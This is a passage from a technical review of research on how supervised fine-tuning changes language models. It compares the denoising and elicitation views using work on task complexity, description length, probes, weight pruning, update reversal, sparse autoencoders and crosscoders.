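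The measurements also need repeating with other settings. Holding the salience threshold and smoothing limit fixed would show how much of the removal comes from these limits changing as the model grows more confident. Replacing hidden words with neutral ones, or leaving them out, would test whether the result depends on the baseline vector. Starting from base models would show whether the first round of SFT has the same effect as the second.

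The most useful test would be to remove the patterns directly and see whether the model improves. Researchers can't delete an interaction from the network, but they can subtract its effect from the model's score. Each run of the model gives a probability for every possible token, so the same masked prompts would yield interactions for all 28 emotion labels. Researchers could identify the patterns that fine-tuning removes for each label, subtract their effects from the untuned model's scores on new comments, and pick the label with the highest remaining score. If denoising is the main benefit of SFT, this edited model should be nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned one. If it is barely more accurate than the untuned model, the improvement from SFT must have another source, such as stronger preserved patterns.

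## Fine-tuning as drawing out abilities the model already has

According to the elicitation view, fine-tuning mainly helps a model make better use of what it already had. This view is correct if stronger preserved patterns explain most of the improvement. It started from the observation that fine-tuning needs surprisingly little data. In 2026, two research groups expressed it as measurable quantities, and Laubrock tested a version of it inside the models.

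### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

Zhou and colleagues based the superficial alignment hypothesis on their 2023 LIMA study, in which 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction follower. Lin and colleagues then got a pretrained model to follow instructions using a carefully designed prompt instead of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from LoRA and similar methods, which adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as it contains.

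Fine-tuning seems to need very few trainable parameters to draw out a model's abilities. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

The main objection is that more data keeps helping. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that performance on many tasks levelled off only after a lot of fine-tuning. They argued that if the ability were already there, a few examples should bring out all of it. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) objected that nobody had defined "superficial". They proposed counting as superficial only what a model can do after researchers retrain its output layer, and found that mathematical reasoning needs more than this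 retraining.

This argument is hard to settle by comparing 1,000 examples with 100 parameters or a one-page prompt, because they are measured in different units. The two formal proposals from 2026 both use bits, though they use them to measure different things.

### Task complexity: how short an adaptation can be

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how long a program has to be to make a given model reach a given score. If $\theta$ is the model's weights, $T$ the task and $\delta$ the target score, the complexity of the task given the model is

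$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

$P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. Standard Python libraries don't count either, so the length covers only the script and any data it needs. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one with a pretrained model.

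No algorithm can find the true minimum length, so the researchers built working programs and recorded the shortest one for each score. Some programs contain a prompt with worked examples. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The longest contain trained LoRA weights or a full set of model weights. The researchers compress any text in a program with the model itself, so passages it already predicts well take up little space.

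The experiments tested three models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, on three tasks: grade-school math problems (GSM8K), translation from English to French (FLORES-200), and instructions that software can check, such as "use only lowercase" (IFEval). On the math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of those bits are probably the Python script, since the script for the prompting methods alone takes about 3,700. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best instruction-following scores required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits (about 1.25 megabytes).

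These amounts are tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. It is hard to explain how 545 bytes could teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the ability already. This is the paper's strongest evidence for elicitation, and it doesn't depend on finding the shortest possible program, because a shorter one would only strengthen the case.

The evidence on post-training is harder to interpret. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, reaching the best math score took a program of about 5 million bits, and reaching the best instruction-following score took 25 million. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the scores further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes performance the model could already achieve much easier to reach.

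Their most dramatic figure is for SmolLM3, which before post-training reached its best math score only with a program of 50 billion bits. We can learn little about the task from that length, because the program is evidently just a fine-tuned copy of the model. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which take 48 billion bits to store at 16 bits each. The training data for the task compress to about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training would be over a thousand times shorter and, if the training is exactly repeatable, would score just as well. The drop from 30 million bits to 10,000 is still large.

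A bigger problem is that post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% in math and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following, and no program the researchers tried raised the pretrained model's scores that much. The developers of both model families had included training material for these two tests in their post-training data, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. Post-training was also extensive. For SmolLM3 it used 37.5 billion different tokens, or about 150 gigabytes of text, and for Olmo 3 it included reinforcement learning as well as SFT.

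Vergara-Browne and colleagues also define the information a model contains about a task as the amount by which access to the model shortens the program. If post-training shortens the program further, then by this definition it adds information about the task. So a shorter program after post-training could mean that the training brought out an ability or taught one. The short programs for pretrained models are much better evidence of existing abilities, because we know how little the researchers added to those models.

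Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the hypothesis needn't cover the last few points of performance on tasks where more data keeps helping. Olmo 3 32B reaches 78.4% in math with a 151-kilobyte program, and their longest programs did little better. Reaching the maximum may take much more information than getting close to it. This is reasonable, but it makes superficiality a matter of degree, and the researchers deliberately set no limit on how long a "short" program can be. Raghavendra and colleagues could accept every measurement and still say that the remaining improvement is real learning.

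### Excess description length: how much a training run absorbed

Donoway and colleagues measure how much useful information a particular training run puts into a model. Suppose a model goes through $n$ training examples, and we record its loss on each one just before it trains on it. The sum of these losses is the number of bits needed to send someone the answers, if the recipient has the same model and trains it in the same way as the answers arrive. Some of those bits taught the model something that also helps on new examples. To find out how many, we subtract what $n$ new examples would still cost with the finished model:

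$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

$\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on test examples. If the losses on four comments are 2.3, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9 bits and the final test loss is 0.8 bits, the excess description length (EDL) is $6.0-3.2=2.8$ bits.

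Memorising labels doesn't add to the EDL. If the labels are random, a model may memorise them all, but it can't predict the next one before seeing it, and its test loss doesn't improve. The EDL is therefore about zero, however long the training lasts.

Two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, applied to the emotion task, show how eliciting differs from teaching. In the first, the model already recognises all 28 labels perfectly, but the dataset uses numbers instead of names. The model assigns equal probability to 28 possible numberings, each of which gives the first comment a different number. Encoding the first answer therefore takes $\log_2 28\approx 4.8$ bits, and that answer reveals which numbering is right. Later answers take no further bits, so the EDL stays at 4.8 bits however many examples follow.

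In the second toy model, the comments contain $K=1{,}000$ slang terms that the model has never seen, one per comment and chosen at random. A comment costs $\Delta=3$ extra bits if its term is still unfamiliar. After $n$ comments, the share of terms the model hasn't met is about $e^{-n/K}$. The model has by then paid about $K\Delta(1-e^{-n/K})$ bits for new terms, and $n$ further comments would still cost it $n\Delta e^{-n/K}$. Subtracting gives

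$$\text{EDL}\approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

| Training examples | Eliciting: total bits | Eliciting: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.048 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 0.005 | 793 | 0.79 |
| 1,790 | 4.8 | 0.003 | 1,603 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 0.0005 | 2,999 | 0.30 |

When training only elicits an ability, each additional example adds less, so the bits per example fall from the start, whereas they rise at first when training teaches a new ability. After only 100 examples, the model has learned some slang but will fail on most new comments, so little of what it learned shows up in the test loss. The bits per example peak at about 1,790 examples, once the model has seen most of the slang terms.

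Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments that fit these predictions, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a TinyStories model, but leave the details to a companion paper. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation. The task then behaved like eliciting instead of teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is a good check because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves and so knew it was there.

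A rise in bits per example doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model a new ability. In Donoway and colleagues' analysis of answer formats, bits per example also rise at first if the model needs several examples to pick up the format, so it matters whether the peak comes after a few dozen examples or after thousands. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the answer that requires the ability, which is the opposite of scoring only the first token of a long legal answer.

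EDL also depends on the training setup. A model that starts with a very low learning rate accumulates more loss during its first pass through the data, even if the final result is the same. In the May 2026 runs, the learning rate was still rising throughout the first epoch, so an EDL calculated from those runs would probably be too high.

Neither EDL nor program length shows what changed inside a model. Donoway and colleagues point out that EDL would be the same whether a model reduced its test loss through something like understanding or by exploiting a statistical regularity.

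### What a model represents and what it answers

Researchers who look inside fine-tuned models have often found mechanisms that were there before fine-tuning. In a 2024 study of how models keep track of entities in a text, Prakash and colleagues reported that fine-tuning tends to enhance existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones. In November 2026, Laubrock went further by measuring what a model represents separately from what it answers.

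One test used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, to test whether the model represents a statement's truth. The model's preference for "True" or "False" showed whether its answers used that information. The table gives sensitivity scores for both the probe and the model's preference. Zero is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means that the model tends to prefer the wrong answer. The table also includes scores for affirmative statements about various facts.

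| Statements | Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Negated | Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Negated | OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 |
| Various facts | OLMo 2 7B | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Various facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

The probe separated true from false negated statements perfectly in every base model. Before SFT, the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus barely reflected this distinction or reversed it, and SFT corrected them. The OLMo 3 base model already answered perfectly, and SFT made it slightly worse. On the various facts, the base models' answers were already fairly close to the probe in accuracy, and SFT changed little. So fine-tuning helped most where a model represented something that its answers didn't reflect, as the elicitation view predicts.

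Probes can mislead, because a model may contain information that it never uses. Laubrock therefore also exchanged internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model. Laubrock ran both versions on a prompt, copied the fine-tuned model's state at certain words and one layer into the base model, and let the base model finish. If the base model then answers correctly, the copied states contain what it was missing.

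In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, copying the states halfway through the network at the words after the statement ("Answer with one word") completely repaired the base model. Copying the states at the statement itself had no effect in Apertus. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model turns existing information into an answer.

OLMo 2 is an exception. At layer 12 of 32, the statement's own states transferred 82% of the repair, although the base model did all the remaining processing. They still transferred 75% when the statement came before the question, so the question couldn't have affected how the model encoded the statement. In this model, SFT changed the encoding of negated statements, and the base model's later layers could already use the improved encoding. In Apertus and two Gemma 3 models, the maximum transfer from the statement's states ranged from 19% to 45%.

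SFT didn't add information that was missing altogether, since the base model's state at the end of the prompt already encoded whether the statement was true. But it did change how the model encodes the text itself, which goes beyond reading out existing information. Calling this elicitation is defensible only if the term also covers making that information available earlier or in a more usable form.

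### Drawing out the wrong thing

Laubrock's other main test shows that elicitation need not improve a model's answers. Models from six families judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers were often close to chance or worse. Post-training lowered the models' sensitivity by a further 0.34 on average. In models with released intermediate versions, most of the decline came during SFT.

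Laubrock suspected that the outcome depends on whether the training data contain valid examples of the judgment. OLMo 2's SFT data included 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but a search found no requests to judge whether a text was AI-written. To test this directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments about news articles, using LoRA for one epoch. Control runs used either authorship judgments with random labels or judgments about the article's topic.

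| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Students' chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

About 2,000 correct labels were enough to make the model very good at judging news and fairly good at judging textbook summaries. The same labels made it worse than chance at judging chat messages. Probes showed almost no change in how the model represented the texts.

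Laubrock trained a probe to recognise AI-written news in the base model, before any fine-tuning, and applied it to the chat messages. It tended to label AI-written messages as human and human-written ones as AI. The fine-tuned model's answers correlated with the probe's scores (rank correlation 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels). Classifiers based only on words or strings of characters in the news articles predicted the answers less well (0.32 and 0.43). Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answer to a signal that the base model already had, which was valid for news but misleading for chats.

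Fine-tuning here elicited a shortcut the model already had, so whether a pattern existed before fine-tuning and whether it is reliable are separate questions. This shortcut could count as reliable under the generalizability ratio $\gamma$, as could the link between a delivery company's name and annoyance.

Classifiers that count words did as well as the study's probes at telling AI texts from human ones, so the signal may be little more than vocabulary and style. The training experiment used a single base model, and the largest model in the study has 12 billion parameters. The results may not hold for much larger models or more demanding skills.

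### How elicitation differs from denoising

In elicitation, a model can improve by starting to use something it already represents, while everything else stays the same. This differs from the denoising view, in which a model improves because fine-tuning removes noise.

It's easy to confuse the two when we measure only outputs. Take the statement about Bokaro, which is in India, and suppose that a base model's score for "True" is −2 whenever "Bokaro" and "China" are both visible, whether or not "not" is visible, and 0 otherwise. This imitates the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, in which the direction that separated true from false simple statements ignored the negation. After fine-tuning, the score is +2 when all three words are visible and otherwise the same as before. The AND effects are:

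| Words | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| "Bokaro", "China" | −2 | −2 |
| "Bokaro", "not", "China" | 0 | +4 |

Zhang and colleagues would count the three-word effect as a new interaction, but Laubrock would find nothing new in it, because a probe could already detect that the statement was true.

A removed interaction likewise shows only that the model no longer uses a pattern for this answer. If fine-tuning stops the answer from depending on certain words, their interaction disappears from the list, but the model may still represent everything those words conveyed, and another prompt might bring the interaction back.

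Denoising is also limited by how much information a small change to the model can carry. Specifying 100 arbitrary interactions out of the roughly 2,000 possible in a ten-word comment takes about 570 bits, and the next comment has a different set. A prompt of a few hundred bits, or an update to 100 parameters, can't specify which patterns to delete in each comment. If such a small change removes many patterns, they must have a common cause that it can switch off, such as the model's uncertainty about what kind of answer to give. The noise would then disappear because the model had settled on the task, and it would be hard to separate elicitation from denoising.

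Li and Liu's broad definition of elicitation would even include most successful denoising. The two views differ on what causes the improvement, and the subtraction test from the previous section could reveal the cause. If the improvement comes from a changed readout, subtracting the patterns that fine-tuning removed should help little, and strengthening the right existing patterns should help much more.

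The two views agree most about the preserved interactions. Under both, a model keeps its reliable patterns, and if fine-tuning draws out existing abilities, we would expect these patterns to strengthen, as they did. But stronger patterns don't always mean better answers. If fine-tuning doubled the model's score for every label, the model would become more confident but still choose the same labels. To label more comments correctly, the model has to strengthen some patterns relative to others, as OLMo 2 and Apertus did with negation. We can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' loss curves whether this happened or the model only became more confident in general.

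## What fine-tuning changes in weights, features and circuits

Researchers who compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning get very different answers about how much has changed. In one small model, the internal states before and after fine-tuning had a similarity of at least 0.96, but when Chopra passed the same states through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the similarity fell as low as 0.56. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different kinds of change, and a large change isn't necessarily an important one.

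### Removing weak components from a pretrained model

The best evidence that pretrained weights contain something like noise comes from an experiment with no fine-tuning at all. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Component $i$ measures how far the input lies along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, deleted the weakest components from one matrix and left the rest of the model alone. They call the method LASER. (They also call the weak components "higher-order", which has nothing to do with the order of an interaction.)

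For each task, they tried many matrices and cut sizes, kept the combination that did best on 20% of the questions, and tested it on the other 80%.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | GPT-J | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| CounterFact (facts) | Llama 2 7B | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Epistemic reasoning | Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 63.4% |
| Gender from a short biography | GPT-J | 70.9% | 97.5% |
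| HotPotQA (harder questions) | GPT-J | 19.6% | 19.5% |

The gains are uneven, but some are very large for an edit that only deletes things. On CounterFact, GPT-J improved most on facts that are rare in its training data.

When Sharma and colleagues then kept only the weak components, the model produced common words such as "the" and "of", or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the weak and strong components give conflicting answers, and that the model produces a generic word when it uses both.

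*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports that the full model continues "Madrid is located in" with "the", while the cut model continues it with "Spain". "The" is a reasonable prediction, since plenty of web pages say that Madrid is located in the centre of Spain. The cut also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting its own training text, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0. So at least some of what LASER removes is useful for continuing web text and is a problem only when someone wants a one-word answer.

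LASER also supports the elicitation view, for the same reason as the very short programs in the previous section. GPT-J has 28 layers with two eligible matrices each, so ten possible cut sizes give 560 options. Choosing one takes about nine bits, which is far too few to teach a model thousands of facts.

Later work points the same way. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, sped up the search by calculating how the loss would respond to a change in each component's strength:

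$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_i}=u_i^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\,v_i$$

One group of researchers split weight matrices into blocks, pruned each block separately, and needed only 100 examples to choose among the pruned versions. Accuracy rose by up to 24.6 percentage points. They think 100 examples are enough because adapting to a task mostly means learning how its questions and answers are phrased.

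The paper's selection rule looks backwards as written. A positive derivative means that weakening the component would lower the loss, but the paper recommends pruning where the derivative is negative. Perhaps the code flips the sign. This discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracy gains, since the method tests each candidate before keeping one, but it makes the gradient a doubtful guide to which components are noise.

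SFT and LASER have a similar effect on a model's output. Ye, Yang and colleagues, whose experiments come next, note that fine-tuned models usually give less probability to filler words such as "the" and "a". This similarity doesn't show that SFT weakens the components that LASER removes. Researchers could check by applying LASER to a model before and after fine-tuning. If SFT had already removed the noise, LASER should help the fine-tuned model much less than the original.

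Fine-tuning also seems to work best on the strong components of weight matrices, according to some evidence. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) describes a method that trains only selected weights, chosen after reducing each matrix to a few of its components. In a test with Llama 2 7B on arithmetic, keeping the strongest components gave significantly better results than keeping the weakest or a random selection. This suggests that useful fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's main structure, though it doesn't rule out some noise removal.

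### Updates that a model can do without

Other researchers have tested how much of the weight update a fine-tuned model needs. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced a method called DARE, which subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, sets a random share $p$ of the differences to zero, and divides the rest by $1-p$. With $p=0.9$, about one difference in ten remains and is multiplied by ten. Models often performed about as well as before, and some large ones did so even with 99% of the differences removed.

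The information in the update is spread over many weights, and a sample of them is enough to recover it. The method drops a random 90% of the update, and dropping a different random 90% would work just as well. No particular part of the update is therefore useless, and the result doesn't show that 90% of it is noise.

A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose an output depends on 4,096 weights, and fine-tuning changes each one so that it contributes an extra $c$. The total change is $4{,}096c$. After dropping 90% and rescaling, the average result is the same, with a typical error of

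$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\times\sqrt{4{,}096}\;c=3\times64c=192c$$

or about 5% of the change. If the contributions had random signs instead, the total would typically be only $64c$, and the error would be three times as large as the change itself. DARE therefore preserves coordinated changes and scrambles uncoordinated ones. The scrambling does little harm as long as the whole update is small next to the original weights.

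In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) undid chosen fine-tuning updates instead of random ones. They fine-tuned five pretrained Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on factual questions such as where a place is located, then tested them on other questions without reference material. They sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the pretrained model already completed them correctly.

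Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples. Models trained on 1,920 examples scored up to 14 percentage points lower, but this headline figure compares two different kinds of data. The 1,920 examples were facts that Llama 3 8B never completed correctly, while the 240 were facts it completed correctly a quarter to half of the time. When the kind of data was the same, accuracy was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240 for the unknown facts, and about 1.6 points lower for the partly known ones.

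Each model saw every example only once, so repetition can't explain the decline. The decline also came early. With eight examples per step, 240 examples take 30 steps and 1,920 take 240 steps. Zhang and colleagues' useful first stage covered about 64,000 examples, so the harm that Ye and colleagues measured would fall well within that stage. The tasks are very different, but this makes it hard to treat the first stage as a general period of noise removal.

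Ye and colleagues next returned the most-changed weights to their original values, starting with 1% and going up to 60%. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B performed with no weights restored and with the best of these percentages restored.

| How often the original model completed the training facts | 240 examples, as trained | 240, best after undoing | 1,920 examples, as trained | 1,920, best after undoing |
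|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 59.8% | 45.0% | 55.4% |
| Up to 25% | 58.0% | 59.8% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 59.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 54.7% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

Undoing part of the update helped in every row. It also improved accuracy on the training questions, so the undone changes weren't simply memorised answers. The results for the best settings are slightly inflated, because each setting was chosen from seven by its score on the test questions.

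The last column shows that, for facts the model already completed correctly at least a quarter of the time, the larger dataset gave equal or better results once Ye and colleagues had undone the harmful changes. This suggests, though they don't emphasise it, that the model had learned something useful from the extra examples and that other changes had been hiding it.

Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates are unnecessary. The 20% of weights that changed most account for over 90% of the total change, but the researchers ranked weights by their "rate" of change. This seems to mean change relative to a weight's original size, in which case weights that started near zero will rank highest even if fine-tuning moved every weight equally. If 8 billion weights followed a bell curve and all moved equally, the top 1% would account for about 80% of the total relative change and the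 top 20% for about 94%. Ye and colleagues report 71% and 92%. On this reading, they undid closer to a fifth of the update than nine tenths.

Restoring 60% of the weights to their original values reduced accuracy to below 4% in every case, although the remaining weights accounted for only about 1% of the total change by this measure. On a summarisation task, the model's output no longer shared any words with the reference summaries. This is far worse than a return to the original model's abilities would produce, and looks more like empty or broken output. It suggests that the many small updates were essential in combination.

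Researchers have found two kinds of noise in weights. LASER removes noise that was there before fine-tuning, while Ye and colleagues undo noise that fine-tuning added. Only the first kind could support the claim that SFT helps by denoising. The second supports Zhang and colleagues' other claim, that fine-tuning soon starts to do harm, although the harm depended heavily on the data.

### Scaling the whole update

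Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, leave the weights alone and split what each layer computes. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running internal state. If $x_l$ is the state when it reaches layer $l$, then

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\underbrace{f_{\text{PT}}(x_l)}_{\text{pretraining part}}+\underbrace{\big[f_{\text{FT}}(x_l)-f_{\text{PT}}(x_l)\big]}_{\text{fine-tuning part}}$$

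where $f_{\text{PT}}$ is the layer in the pretrained model and $f_{\text{FT}}$ the same layer after fine-tuning. TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, adds up each part over all the layers and reports the fine-tuning part's share of the two sizes.

The split adds and subtracts the same quantity, so it would be exact for any two models with matching layers. Nuti and colleagues motivate it with the idea that fine-tuning adds new circuits to old ones, but the fine-tuning part can equally well be a removal. For example, if the original layer pushes a sarcastic comment 3 units towards "admiration" and the fine-tuned layer pushes it only 1 unit, the fine-tuning part is −2.

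The effect of fine-tuning, as measured by TuCo, depends on the prompt. TuCo was higher for chat messages than for web text in all nine models tested, and in eight of them it separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. When processing an ordinary web page, a fine-tuned model apparently does much of the same computation as it did before fine-tuning.

Nuti and colleagues also multiplied the fine-tuning part by factors from 0.75 to 1.25. When they chose a factor for each subject, average scores on MMLU, a broad exam of 57 subjects, rose by 1.0% to 2.7% depending on the model. They chose the factors on separate questions, so the gains aren't just luck on the test. The gains suggest that the size of the update isn't quite right for any given subject, which is unsurprising when the training covered so many things at once. They don't show that there was generally too much or too little fine-tuning,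 because the factors could either strengthen or weaken it. Many of these models had also gone through preference training, so the results aren't about SFT alone.

### Why one measure gives 0.96 and another 0.56

The two similarity figures come from Chopra's study of Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks and compared their internal states with the original's on 100 held-out examples per task (13 for tool calling). For the three larger tasks, the figures at layer 22 were:

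| Task | Raw states, after 2,000 examples | SAE features, after 400 | SAE features, after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |

These are cosine similarities, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. More than half of the drop in SAE similarity had happened by the first checkpoint. This fits the general pattern of fast early change, but we can't tell from it whether the early change was removal, reweighting or something new.

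Raw cosine similarity makes the change look smaller than it is. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, so the new state extends 0.29 units sideways for every unit along the old direction. Internal states also tend to share a large component, which raises their similarity. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, although they share only the 10. An SAE subtracts a fixed offset before computing features, which can remove some of this shared component.

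On the other hand, SAE similarity can make the change look larger than it is. Each feature in this kind of SAE has a threshold and outputs exactly zero below it. Suppose eight features all have a threshold of 1. Four start at 1.05 and four at 0.95, so the first four are active. Fine-tuning nudges two of the active ones down to 0.95 and two of the inactive ones up to 1.05:

| | Cosine similarity, before and after |
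|---|---|
| The eight values before thresholding | 0.998 |
| The features the SAE reports | 0.500 |

Half the active features have changed, though no value moved by more than 0.1. This happens more easily with large dictionaries, because they contain many similar features that can replace one another. Chopra used up to 262,144 features for states of 1,152 numbers.

The SAE's dictionary is also frozen after learning its features from the original model. If fine-tuning created a feature that the original lacked, the SAE could only represent it as a mixture of old features or miss it. A low similarity is therefore not evidence of new features. A random control like the one proposed for the interaction method would help too. If random changes of the same size also lowered SAE similarity to about 0.56, the drop would be better evidence about the SAE than about fine-tuning.

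Chopra also reports that safety training mostly affects earlier layers, with 30 changed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts follow from the method, which looked for unusually disruptive directions in the change and then listed the ten features that each direction switched on or off most often. It found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Safety training may really affect earlier layers more, but the evidence is three directions against one, in one small model.

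The small numbers also weaken the claim that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. For MultiNLI, four of the ten features listed at layer 22 related to computer code. Still, updating every weight in a model probably disturbs some features that are irrelevant to the task, and the other tasks show similar side effects.

### Features that seem to exist only after fine-tuning

Researchers looking for new features need a dictionary of features that covers both the base model and the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder for this in 2024. It learns a single list of features and gives each one two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost no length, the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

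Many of these apparently new features turned out to be artefacts of how researchers trained crosscoders. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces them to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. In a simplified version, a crosscoder picks the length $a$ of a feature's direction in one model by minimising

$$(s-a)^2+\lambda a$$

where $s$ is the feature's true strength there and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. The best choice is $a=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a feature with strength 2.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 1.5 and 0. The base model has the feature, but the crosscoder reports that it doesn't.

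A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a base feature and a chat feature, which makes the chat feature look new. The researchers developed a way to measure how strongly each feature is present in each model, and found both problems were common when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They then replaced the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active, which greatly reduced the artefacts.

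Some chat-only features remained, and they responded to things like false information in a request, personal questions to the model, and different grounds for refusing. These are among the best candidates for new features. But a base model may represent the same things too weakly or too diffusely for a crosscoder to find, and chat models usually go through more than SFT, so other training may have produced these features.

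### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some of the same researchers found a much cruder kind of change in models fine-tuned on a single topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about baking, and others had learned to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their internal states over the first few words.

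The average difference between the two models' internal states reflected the training topic, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When Minder and colleagues added a multiple of this difference to the internal states of a model trained on baking documents, the model answered a request for a joke with something like a recipe. An AI agent given these differences identified the general training topic in 91% of cases. Without them, the best agent did so in 39%, even after sending 50 prompts to both models.

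To find out what the difference did, the researchers removed it by replacing the fine-tuned model's state with the original's along that one direction, leaving everything else unchanged. This raised the loss on the training documents in all three models tested and lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them. The web text result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, is hard to interpret because the model had drifted so far from its original that replacing its state along almost any direction did some damage.

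Minder and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related text slightly more likely in every context. Their other results support this. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to the 40,000 training documents made the traces much weaker, and adding 80,000 nearly eliminated them on some measures. Broad chat training left few traces or none. But mixing in other text also made the model learn the false facts less well, especially in Llama 3.2 1B.

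The interaction method may miss almost all of a permanent push towards a topic. If the push raises the score for the right answer by the same amount whatever words are visible, it also raises the score when every word is masked, and the interactions describe only differences from that fully masked score. All the examples in GoEmotions ask for an emotion label, so fine-tuning on it could well create such a push. Zhang and colleagues' lists of interactions would then omit part of what the models learned early on and part of what they overfitted.

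### The same components with different connections

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studied mathematical tasks on which the pretrained models did poorly and fine-tuning helped a lot. It identified the circuit that produced the answers at several points during training. The circuit's components stayed largely the same, while the connections between them changed considerably.

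That contrast may partly result from how circuits are defined and compared. A model has hundreds of components but many thousands of connections, so two circuits can share most of their components by chance. If each circuit used a random 80% of the components and 5% of the connections, the two would share, on average, 80% of their components but only 5% of their connections. A connection also counts as part of a circuit only if its estimated effect is large enough, so one that appears new after fine-tuning may have had a weaker effect before.

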